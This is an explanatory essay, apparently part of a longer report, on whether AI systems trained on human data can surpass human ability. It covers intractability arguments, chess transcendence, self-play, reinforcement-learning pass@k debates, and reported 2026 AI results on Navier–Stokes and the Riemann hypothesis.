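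The proof uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives samples of strings of n zeros and ones, each labelled 0 or 1, and must determine which of two cases holds. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that telling these cases apart is intractable. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, the solver could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", run it several times, and test the resulting programs on new samples. If any of them clearly beat a coin toss, a perfect program must exist. The solver could then solve an intractable problem quickly, so Ingenia cannot have such a method.

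Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human only until someone tests it rigorously. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece won't help, because anyone who could quickly build the pieces and put them together would have solved the whole problem, which they say is intractable.

#### The gap between human data and arbitrary data

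Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable but finds a mistake in how the proof uses it. Ingenia's samples come from human behaviour, while the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from almost any source that a computer can imitate efficiently. A method might work on human behaviour but fail on those other sources, and then it could not solve Perfect-vs-Chance or contradict its intractability. The proof does establish that some simple patterns are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

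The proof by van Rooij and colleagues covers data in which a learner would find no usable pattern, such as the output of a cryptographic hash function, which thoroughly scrambles its input. They do not show that human behaviour resembles such data. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. A chess player's moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and people rarely produce random strings of letters.

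Guerzhoy argues that something must be wrong with the proof by replacing human behaviour with a simpler task. The same proof would then show that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a collection that neural networks learned to classify in 2012, or even to tell bright images from dark ones. *10 quick takes about AGI* makes the related point that no fast method solves every case of an intractable problem, but a particular case may have some regularity that makes it easy.

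Guerzhoy considers two ways to repair the proof. One is to define human behaviour mathematically and prove that it is hard to learn, but nobody has such a definition. The other is to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones that scramble their inputs. But people have limited working memory and would need pen and paper, and a learner that saw their written steps might find the task much easier. A repaired proof would also have to account for the built-in biases of particular learning methods. Some neural networks learn from photographs easily because their design suits natural images, and another design might suit human behaviour. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that machines can't learn to behave like people, not that he has proved they can. A version of his criticism appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the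 original proof.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) argues from the fact that physical processes on Earth produced beings with human-level language. If no physical process could do this in a feasible number of steps, either the Earth was extraordinarily lucky or the standard assumptions behind intractability proofs are false. This is a good reply to the broad claim that creating human-level minds is intractable, but it is less relevant to the theorem, because evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour.

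Language models provide more direct evidence. Writing the next word is a human behaviour, and the text so far is the situation. By the refitted scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues, a model like Chinchilla typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14 per cent, while a random choice among tens of thousands of tokens would be right less than 0.01 per cent of the time. No single model can refute a theorem about how difficulty grows with n, but van Rooij and colleagues also claim that existing systems fail to meet even the low standard they set for Ingenia, which is hard to believe for written text.

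### Superhuman results that already exist

Most of these arguments are compatible with the superhuman results that machines have achieved. Deutsch can accept that AlphaZero plays better chess than any person, because he grants that machines can have more speed and memory. Kelly says that machines outdo people in particular dimensions. He also asks why people could not already be at the maximum of intelligence, and AlphaZero shows that they were not, at least in chess. Chollet argues against an explosion of general intelligence and does not deny that specialised programs can beat people. The chess results conflict only with an exaggerated version of his argument, in which a better mind never gains much from the same surroundings.

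Taken literally, the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues concerns machines that behave like people, so it would not apply to AlphaZero, which learned chess without any human games. But the proof goes from arbitrary data to one particular kind, human behaviour, and if that step were valid, the same reasoning would apply to any other kind. AlphaFold, for instance, learned to predict protein shapes from examples. With chemical sequences as the situations and protein shapes as the behaviours, the proof would show that no feasible method could learn to predict the shapes even slightly better than chance, yet AlphaFold predicts them better than the best scientists do.

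Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that AlphaFold handles only proteins of limited length, while their theorem is about what happens as n grows without limit. But people also deal only with situations of limited complexity. If a limit on n is enough to make AlphaFold possible, it could also be enough for a machine that learns to do what people do.

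## Does training on human data hold machines at human level?

AlphaFold learned from measured protein shapes and AlphaZero from its own games, so neither had to copy people. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so a critic could accept every superhuman result in chess and biology and still expect language models to stop at human level.

The argument for a human-level limit starts from the pre-training loss, which is lowest when a model's probabilities exactly match those of human writers. If 30 per cent of writers get a fact wrong, a model with the lowest possible loss gets it wrong 30 per cent of the time. Greater scale brings a model closer to this match. Once the match is exact, no further change can lower the loss, so training does not push the model to become better than the people it copies.

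Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a version of this argument. Suppose that k experts contribute equally to the training data on every question, and that a model learns to copy the mixture perfectly. If R stands for the average quality of the answers, then

R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k)/k

A model that perfectly copies a group of experts performs at their average, so it can't beat the best of them. If three chess players find the best move 30, 40 and 50 per cent of the time, a perfect copy of the three finds it 40 per cent of the time. This argument applies to a model that picks its answers at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has learned. A model could exceed this limit by using those probabilities differently, or by learning from something other than human answers.

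### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting every next word on the internet could require more intelligence than any of the people who wrote it have. His example is a list in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves. The writer only has to choose two primes and multiply them, but a predictor reads the product first and has to work out the primes. For 10,403 they are 101 and 103, which a patient person could find by trial and error. If the primes had a thousand digits each, a computer could still multiply them in an instant, but no publicly known method could recover them on existing computers.

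Ordinary writing often has the same asymmetry. A chemist who writes down a new compound's melting point only has to heat it and read a thermometer, but predicting that number requires knowing a great deal of chemistry.

Yudkowsky's argument shows that the training task doesn't limit a network to human level, but it doesn't show how far training will take the network. Some predictions may be beyond any network anyone could build, and training gives little reward for skills that rarely help. Human brains also predict a world more complicated than themselves throughout life, and people still don't know everything.

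Training a model to predict text can also make it look less able than it is. The best prediction of a schoolchild's homework includes mistakes, even if the model could have done the sums correctly. A model trained only on human text might have abilities above those of most writers but seldom show them. Developers would then need a way to bring these abilities out.

### How a learner can beat its teachers

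Zhang and colleagues tested one way to do so with chess, where players have ratings. They trained networks with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess between players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks learned to predict the next character in a written record of the moves, without being given a board, the players' ratings or the rules. Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish at three strengths, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

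The networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Under the Elo formula, which is close to the Glicko-2 system Zhang and colleagues used, a player rated 500 points higher than an opponent scores about 95 per cent of the points against them. The first network was therefore much stronger than any player whose games it had learned from.

This happened only when the researchers lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move as often as its learned probability suggests. Near zero, it almost always picks the most likely move. Suppose 40 per cent of players find the best move in some position, and the other 60 per cent make various mistakes, with no more than 10 per cent making the same one. A model at temperature 1 finds the best move 40 per cent of the time,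 as the players do, but a model near zero finds it almost every time.

Lowering the temperature works like taking a vote among the players. For the 101 independent voters in the earlier example, each right 60 per cent of the time, the chance that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(101, j) · 0.6^j · 0.4^(101−j) ≈ 0.98

where the sum runs from j = 51 to 101, and C(101, j) is the number of ways to choose which j voters are right. On average 60.6 voters are right, with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so a wrong majority requires a result about two standard deviations below average.

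A majority vote does not correct errors that the voters share. Suppose a common misconception makes every voter wrong on 20 per cent of the questions, and each voter is independently right 75 per cent of the time on the rest. Each voter is still right 60 per cent of the time overall. The majority is right about 80 per cent of the time, because it gets almost all of the unaffected questions right and all of the others wrong. Adding another thousand voters would not improve this. Voting lowers accuracy if each voter is independently right only 40 per cent of the time, because the majority is then right about 2 per cent of the time.

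Zhang and colleagues proved that a low temperature lifts a model above its best teacher exactly when the most popular answers are, on average, better than that teacher's own. This explains why their third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not beat its teachers. The researchers found that play in common positions varied less in this group than in the two weaker ones. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that 1500 players fall short of 2000 players more because of what they all fail to understand than because of random mistakes.

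In the weakest group's network, the gain came mainly from a few positions where a blunder would have greatly reduced its chance of winning. Lowering the temperature raised that chance by an average of about two percentage points per position, but by more than five in some. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not.

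*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds two more ways for a model to outperform the people behind its data. The model can select the right expert for each question, if experts write mostly about what they know. Doctors write more about medicine than lawyers do, for example, so a model can learn medicine from doctors and law from lawyers and outperform either group across the two subjects. A model can also combine knowledge that no single writer had. If one text names a scientist's employer and another gives the employer's address, a model might work out which city the scientist works in. Combining knowledge this way requires training data with varied phrasing and many examples of combined facts.

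Any of these could produce a machine that knows far more than any one person and makes fewer mistakes, but none produces a skill that all the teachers lacked. The taxonomy calls that case skill discovery and leaves it to future work.

### Learning from results instead of from people

Reinforcement learning rewards a result, whether or not any person would have produced it. Self-play applies this to games, and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero showed in 2017 how far it could go. Its network looked at a position and gave a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Training repeated three steps:

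1. **Search:** the program explored possible continuations, concentrating on the moves the network favoured, and produced improved move probabilities π.
2. **Play:** it chose moves from π for both sides until the game ended with a result z, which was 1 or −1.
3. **Update:** it adjusted the network to reduce the error

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · ln p(a)

where the sum runs over the possible moves a. (The full formula also had a small penalty on large parameters.) The second term has the same form as a language model's loss, but the target is different. A language model learns to match what a person wrote, while AlphaGo Zero learned to match the result of its own search, which was usually better than the network's first guess. The improved network then guided a better search, which supplied a better target.

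AlphaGo Zero started with random moves. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind also trained a similar network to predict human experts' moves. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse, so closer imitation of experts did not produce stronger play. AlphaZero later applied AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

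The method depends on exact rules, which let a computer play out millions of games and always identify the winner. Genewein and colleagues suggest that language models could improve in a similar way. A model would use extra computation to produce better answers than it normally gives, and developers would then train the next model on those answers. But for most subjects there is no way to check answers as reliably as the rules of Go determine a winner, and training repeatedly on unfiltered model output can make models worse.

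### New abilities, or better use of old ones?

Mathematics and programming come closest to games, because a computer can check an answer against a known solution or run a program against tests. Developers use these checks to train language models, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably.

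Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training. They used a score called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its expected score on that problem is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original "base" models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

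An invented case with two problems shows how the order can reverse:

| Model | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average score, one attempt | Average score, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model much better at problem A, and it has stopped trying the unusual approach that occasionally solved problem B.

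A base model might get some answers right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on very hard problems that it had rarely solved. It had produced at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already within the base models' range. By contrast, they found that a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions could go beyond its base model's range.

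The conclusion depends on what "within range" means. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network gave some probability to every legal move, so every brilliant game it later played was already possible, yet nobody would say that it could already play Go. Yue and colleagues recognise that almost anything becomes possible with an astronomical number of attempts, so they use numbers that a researcher could actually run, such as 128 or 1,024. This is reasonable, but it means that whether an ability counts as new or as old but rare depends partly on how many attempts researchers can run.

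Several experiments from 2026 also found that training helped models less, or even lowered their scores, when they were allowed many attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised the one-attempt score of a 14-billion-parameter model by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its score with 64 attempts from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), which tested the recall of facts, trained models had a clear advantage with up to 64 attempts, but it shrank as the number approached 256. This suggests that training had mostly made it easier for the models to retrieve facts they already stored.

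Other experiments suggest the opposite, mostly on tasks where a model acts over many steps and sees the result of each. *KARL* (2026) describes a model trained to search for information. Its best result in two attempts was better than its base model's best in sixteen, and it solved some problems that the base model had failed in all sixteen. But sixteen attempts is a small number, and Yue and colleagues had also found trained models ahead with that few. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) provides stronger evidence. The trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew, with several training methods and models, on tasks that included crossing a simulated frozen lake and writing programs over several rounds.

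The kind of reward also seems to matter. Suppose a solution takes 30 correct steps and a model gets each one right half the time. If it earns a reward only for a complete solution, it will need about a billion attempts on average to earn its first reward. If it earns a reward after each correct step and can build on its progress, it will need about two attempts per step, or 60 in all. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when rewards depend only on the final result, in some cases no training method can improve much on the base model without exponentially many rewards.

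*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested this with a 1.7-billion-parameter model that produced a chosen sequence of steps only about 0.5 per cent of the time. Training failed when only the complete sequence earned a reward, but rewards for partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50 per cent. The paper presents this as a new behaviour, but by the standard of Yue and colleagues the model already had it, since a 0.5 per cent chance per attempt gives about a 72 per cent chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. The experiment does show that the choice of reward can determine whether a rare behaviour becomes common. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that ordering the training problems by difficulty often improves results, whether the model is allowed few attempts or many.

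These results suggest that training on single answers to mathematics problems, with a reward only at the end, mostly makes a model more reliable. Interaction, step-by-step rewards and well-ordered problems can also extend its abilities. The dispute has limited bearing on the cap argument, because a base model that found a better answer than any person's once in 10,000 attempts could become superhuman through greater reliability alone, if a computer could recognise that answer. Computers often can in mathematics, and machines have since proved results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

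### The abstraction barrier

A checker can recognise a good answer only after someone has posed the question, and people posed their questions using concepts that other people invented. Genewein and colleagues describe a possible "abstraction barrier", in which models trained mainly on human work may be able to recombine human concepts but not form new ones from raw data. Any superhuman performance would then come from speed and memory alone.

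They credit the hypothesis to Alexander Lerchner, one of their co-authors. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), he argues that symbols don't exist in physics by themselves. According to the summary in *Computation Enables Action*, a reply to him, someone who already has experiences and concepts must divide continuous physical reality into a finite set of symbols. In a computer chip, for example, voltages vary continuously, and engineers decided which ones count as 0 and which as 1. Lerchner calls whoever makes this division the mapmaker, and concludes that a computer can simulate consciousness but not have it.

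Even if symbols have meaning only for an observer, that does not directly limit what a machine can discover. By manipulating symbols, a machine could still find a pattern that no observer had noticed. Image networks, for example, learn to detect edges without anyone defining an edge. Experiments are needed to find out whether a network could form a concept as powerful as force or energy in this way, because a theory of consciousness can't settle the question.

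Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as usual, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

They are probably right, but no person alive in 1650 could have done it either. People needed more than 250 years, better telescopes and a long series of experiments. A fairer test would give the machine the same opportunities, including many copies to share the work. Genewein and colleagues accept that groups of machines might go far beyond human level even if each machine stayed behind the barrier. They add that any new concept has to be tested against the physical world, so experiments would limit the speed of discovery.

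Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, makes a more specific argument by distinguishing three kinds of reasoning. Deduction works out the consequences of a rule, induction infers a rule from many cases, and abduction proposes a new explanation for a puzzling fact. Zahavy argues that Einstein had too little data to reach general relativity by induction, and that nobody can deduce a theory's starting assumptions because deduction begins from them. He thinks a language model could do the deductive part if given those assumptions, but that it is "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump that produced them. The Einstein example shows that discovery sometimes requires more than fitting data. It is weaker evidence that no language model could make such a jump, since that depends on what networks can learn rather than on how Einstein worked.

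### Models that know only the past

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a more realistic version of the test. Developers would train a model only on knowledge from before 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. By 1911 the mathematics and most of the physics Einstein needed existed.

Nobody can run this test by questioning an ordinary model, because the answer is in its training data. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows the effect of this exposure in a 20-billion-parameter model. The model was given descriptions of pairs of rival scientific explanations, such as Einstein's and Lorentz's accounts of fast-moving bodies, and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the evidence. It was right 87 per cent of the time when the descriptions used the real names, but only 48 per cent of the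 time, about chance, when meaningless labels replaced them. Even with the labels, it got relativity right every time, because the formula revealed the answer.

Researchers have trained "vintage" models on old texts. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Nature*, describes one by the independent researcher Michael Hla. He trained it on texts from before 1900 and gave it observations that had led to quantum theory and relativity. One of its answers suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but the model did not develop the idea. It failed on most questions, imitating the phrasing of old physics books without connecting the facts.

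In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. They showed models trained on the same pre-1931 text a few example programs in Python, a language invented about 60 years later, and asked for new ones. With 100 attempts per problem, the models wrote some correct programs. This is good evidence that a model can learn something absent from its training data, although the examples in the prompt supplied the new concepts.

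A model trained on old texts can still contain later knowledge. Levine and colleagues call such models free of contamination "by construction", yet Zhang Jiaxin reports that theirs could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. A wrongly dated scan or a modern introduction to an old book may add later facts to the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures the problem with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak. Even one leaked paragraph about curved space could spoil a discovery test.

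The early failures are also weak evidence about what larger models could do. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the developers hoped to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text. They would then need to train the model to reason without modern problems, because those contain modern ideas.

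Experimenters can avoid leaks altogether by testing models in artificial worlds with hidden laws, which *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends as an alternative to historical cutoffs. Zhang Jiaxin describes one such test, in which the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different wrong law for each system.

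*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) tested whether recent language models could discover altered laws by exploring the worlds they governed. A discovery counted only if the model stated the law correctly and had collected enough evidence for it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 16.7 per cent of the time, and the other ten models with published scores never did. Claude Opus 5 stated the law correctly 16.7 per cent of the time, compared with Astra's 19 per cent, but never with enough evidence. Astra's successes show that a language model can find a law that it could not have learned from text. But the models had to describe these laws using familiar concepts, by naming the objects affected, the conditions, the triggers and the constants. Finding such a law is closer to measuring gravity on an unfamiliar planet than to inventing the concept of gravity.

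## Results that went beyond what people had achieved

The results that machines achieved in games and mathematics, where the best people had tried for years, are much more impressive than finding a hidden law in an artificial world. Search, large teams of agents and human guidance contributed to these results along with the networks, so how much of the success can be credited to scaling depends on how much each contributed.

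### Games

Both people and programs have ratings in chess, so the gap between them can be estimated. Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2,882, from 2014, is the highest rating of any human player. Lists based on games between programs put the strongest at around 3,600. The two scales may not match exactly, since programs and top players seldom meet, but a gap of 718 points would give Carlsen at his best an expected score per game of

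1 / (1 + 10^(718/400)) ≈ 0.016

That is about three draws in a hundred games.

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, got only part of its strength from its trained network. DeepMind rated the full program at 5,185 on its own scale. When the network picked moves without searching ahead, it rated 3,055, well below the 3,739 of the version that beat Lee Sedol. The network alone was probably weaker than the top professionals, and adding search made the program far stronger than they were.

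Chess programs improved steadily for decades, so people could predict that they would surpass the best human players. In Go, the best programs of 2014 still needed a head start of about four stones against strong professionals, but two years later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo used a different method from earlier Go programs, so extrapolating from their progress would not have predicted its win.

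A program with a superhuman rating can still have weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into blunders that a decent amateur would avoid. People then learned the technique and beat KataGo without a computer's help. Ordinary opponents had never looked for this weakness, so it had not lowered KataGo's rating.

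*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can learn what such a program has learned. The researchers searched AlphaZero's network for directions, or patterns of activity, that distinguished the positions where it chose one kind of plan over another. They kept a direction only if training on examples of it improved a weaker version of AlphaZero and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. They illustrated each remaining "concept" with a set of chess positions.

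Four leading grandmasters first tried to solve some of these positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and finally tried new positions that used the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. With only four players and no comparison group, some of the gain could have come from practice. The researchers had also discarded every concept that the weaker network failed to learn, which favored concepts that were easier to teach. Some superhuman chess knowledge is therefore teachable, but we can't tell from this experiment how much.

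Evidence from Go covers far more players. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5 million moves by professionals since 1950. Their decisions improved markedly after AlphaGo appeared, though they are still far weaker than the programs. They also made more moves that nobody had tried before, so they were doing more than memorising the program's openings.

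### The Navier–Stokes singularity

Mathematics has no such rating scale, but a famous open problem sets a standard of its own, because good mathematicians have tried it and failed. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity u of a fluid changes:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here p is the pressure divided by the density, ν is the viscosity (internal friction), and f is any outside force. The condition on the right means that the fluid cannot be compressed. Since 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for settling whether motion that starts smooth must stay smooth.

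OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, describes a fluid that starts at rest, is acted on only by a smooth force, and forms a shrinking vortex whose speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The fluid's energy stays finite throughout, which is possible because the vortex shrinks as it speeds up. Kinetic energy is proportional to volume times the square of speed, so if a region halves in width in every direction each time its speed doubles, its energy halves (4 × 1/8 = 1/2).

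The strategy came from two people, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and his adviser, Diego Córdoba. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, most specialists were using computer simulations to look for a breakdown when Martínez-Zoroa, in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, developed a method that didn't need simulations. He and Córdoba stacked infinitely many "layers", each a well-behaved solution, so that the total broke down. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explained on Mastodon that each new layer is a small, rapidly varying correction, which the slower layers amplify exponentially until it dominates.

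By 2023 the pair had made this work for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but only with a badly behaved force. Each layer needed a smooth force, yet the sum of all the forces was not smooth. A sum of waves has the same problem:

sin(2x)/2 + sin(4x)/4 + sin(8x)/8 + …

Every term is smooth and the terms shrink, but taking the slope multiplies the k-th term by 2^k, which cancels the shrinking, so the sum is a curve too jagged to have a slope anywhere. If the k-th term had a size of 2^(−k²) instead, the terms would shrink fast enough to keep every derivative bounded, and the sum would be smooth. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa still needed layers whose forces added up to a smooth total while the velocity blew up, and AI found them. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

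OpenAI used an internal model that it described as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, its staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, and set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a breakdown in the Euler equations with no outside force. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler solution, encouraged groups to try different approaches, and shared the most useful findings between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

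The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is nearly 100 billion words, or roughly 1,200 years of continuous speech. If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, their combined working time would have been about 100 years. No human team could have generated and compared so many attempts in four days. Quanta Magazine reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost at several million dollars.

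It is harder to say which factor mattered most. OpenAI switched to a further-trained version of the model during the run, and it did not report a comparison with the older model using 10,000 agents or the new one using ten. The agents also started from a good human idea. The result is strong evidence that many copies of a network, given some direction, can finish what people had begun, but it shows little about how much size alone contributed.

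The rumour may have helped, since people will put more into a problem if they know it is within reach. The rumour turned out to be about work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who had used several companies' models to find a breakdown in the Euler equations with a smooth force. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI adopted their approach after hearing of it. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck denied that their work had influenced OpenAI's and said that the company had not used their prompts or proofs. OpenAI added that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Whoever is right, two AI-assisted teams made the force smooth within weeks of each other, which suggests that the step was within reach of current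 models.

At least one expert anticipated the solution. On 3 September, five days before the announcement, Tao (2026) called a mainly AI-generated solution an "increasingly realistic" scenario and worried that it would spoil the problem as a source of new ideas. He based his warning on what AI had recently done in the field, not on any measurement of smaller models.

### The months before the Riemann proof

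The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s where the sum itself makes no sense. The places where ζ(s) is zero control how the prime numbers are spread out. Apart from some well-understood ones, all these zeros have a real part between 0 and 1, and Riemann conjectured that the real part is always exactly 1/2, so that they lie on a single line.

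AI's progress towards this problem looks fairly steady if one lists what models could do at each stage. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* covers the first three entries below. The others draw on Smithsonian Magazine, Anthropic, and TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026).

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Several models solve five of six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. |
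| November 2025 | Mathematicians report that AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system, slightly improved the best known solutions to 23 of 67 problems and matched them on 36. |
| February 2026 | Models solve more than half of ten research questions chosen by mathematicians. |
| Earlier in 2026 | An OpenAI model solves a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic's Fable model finds a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra. |
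| August 2026 | Claude raises the proved share of zeta zeros on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's agents solve the Navier–Stokes problem. |
| October 2026 | OpenAI releases hundreds of results, including one on a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. |
| November 2026 | Alpöge and Claude prove the full hypothesis. |

The August result began when Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. His later messages were mostly encouragement. The whole effort used 31 million output tokens, less than 1/4,000 of what OpenAI's agents used on Navier–Stokes.

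Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it noticed that it could combine two lines of earlier research. Some mathematicians had recently freed a 1973 method of Hugh Montgomery's from its assumption that the hypothesis was true, and Enrico Bombieri had written a relevant paper in 2000. In Claude's argument, zeros on the line correspond to positive directions of a certain mathematical object and zeros off it to negative ones. Claude then used two totals to force a minimum number of positive directions. A simple inequality works in a similar way. For any list of numbers with a positive sum, of which P are positive,

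P ≥ (sum of the numbers)² / (sum of their squares)

If 100 numbers add up to 80 and their squares add up to 100, at least 64 of them must be positive, even if nobody knows which.

Brian Conrey proved in 1989 that at least 40 per cent of the zeros lie on the line, so people had added less than two percentage points in the following decades. Claude added nearly 26 more by combining ideas that had all already been published. Experts could have combined them too, and the model's advantage on this problem seems to have been breadth and persistence.

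The result was a misleading sign of what came next. Anthropic wrote that it did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis, and the eventual proof took another route. No one could extend the trend from 67 to 100 per cent either. Even a proof that 100 per cent of the zeros lie on the line would allow exceptions rare enough for their share to shrink to zero.

OpenAI's release of 6 October came closer. It included work on the "quasi-Riemann" hypothesis, which says that the zeros stay at least some fixed distance from the edge of the strip. According to TechSpot, Tao called this the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years and predicted that a team of people and AI might solve the full problem by 2050. Such a team solved it in November. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that forecasters on Metaculus were also far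 off. In July they expected a solution in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they still expected one around 2035. Mowshowitz notes that many of them do not update their answers continually, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier.

The results were good evidence that models were moving from school contests to research and then to famous problems, but they were not enough to predict which famous problem models would solve next, or when. A proof is all-or-nothing, and the partial results along the way were too few and too different from one another to show a trend.

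### How Alpöge and Claude proved it

Alpöge's timeline, which Mowshowitz summarises, starts with an AI-generated result that OpenAI, a rival company, announced on 6 October and ends with the proof on 16 November, less than six weeks later. OpenAI's result concerned a method that Sergei Stepanov had developed for a simpler analogue of the Riemann hypothesis, in which curves over finite number systems replace the whole numbers.

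Stepanov's method limits how many points a curve can have by constructing a function that is zero several times over at each point, a number called the multiplicity. If a polynomial of degree 1,000 has zeros of multiplicity 20, it can have at most 50 of them, because 50 × 20 = 1,000. Mathematicians normally find multiplicity by taking derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

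Alpöge writes that he thought of combining two ideas from a toy version of the problem and guided the work to the right setting for it. The substitute for multiplicity was the theta lift, an operation that turns one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested using a chain of about √X lifts to study the primes up to X, or about 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge says this suggestion would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

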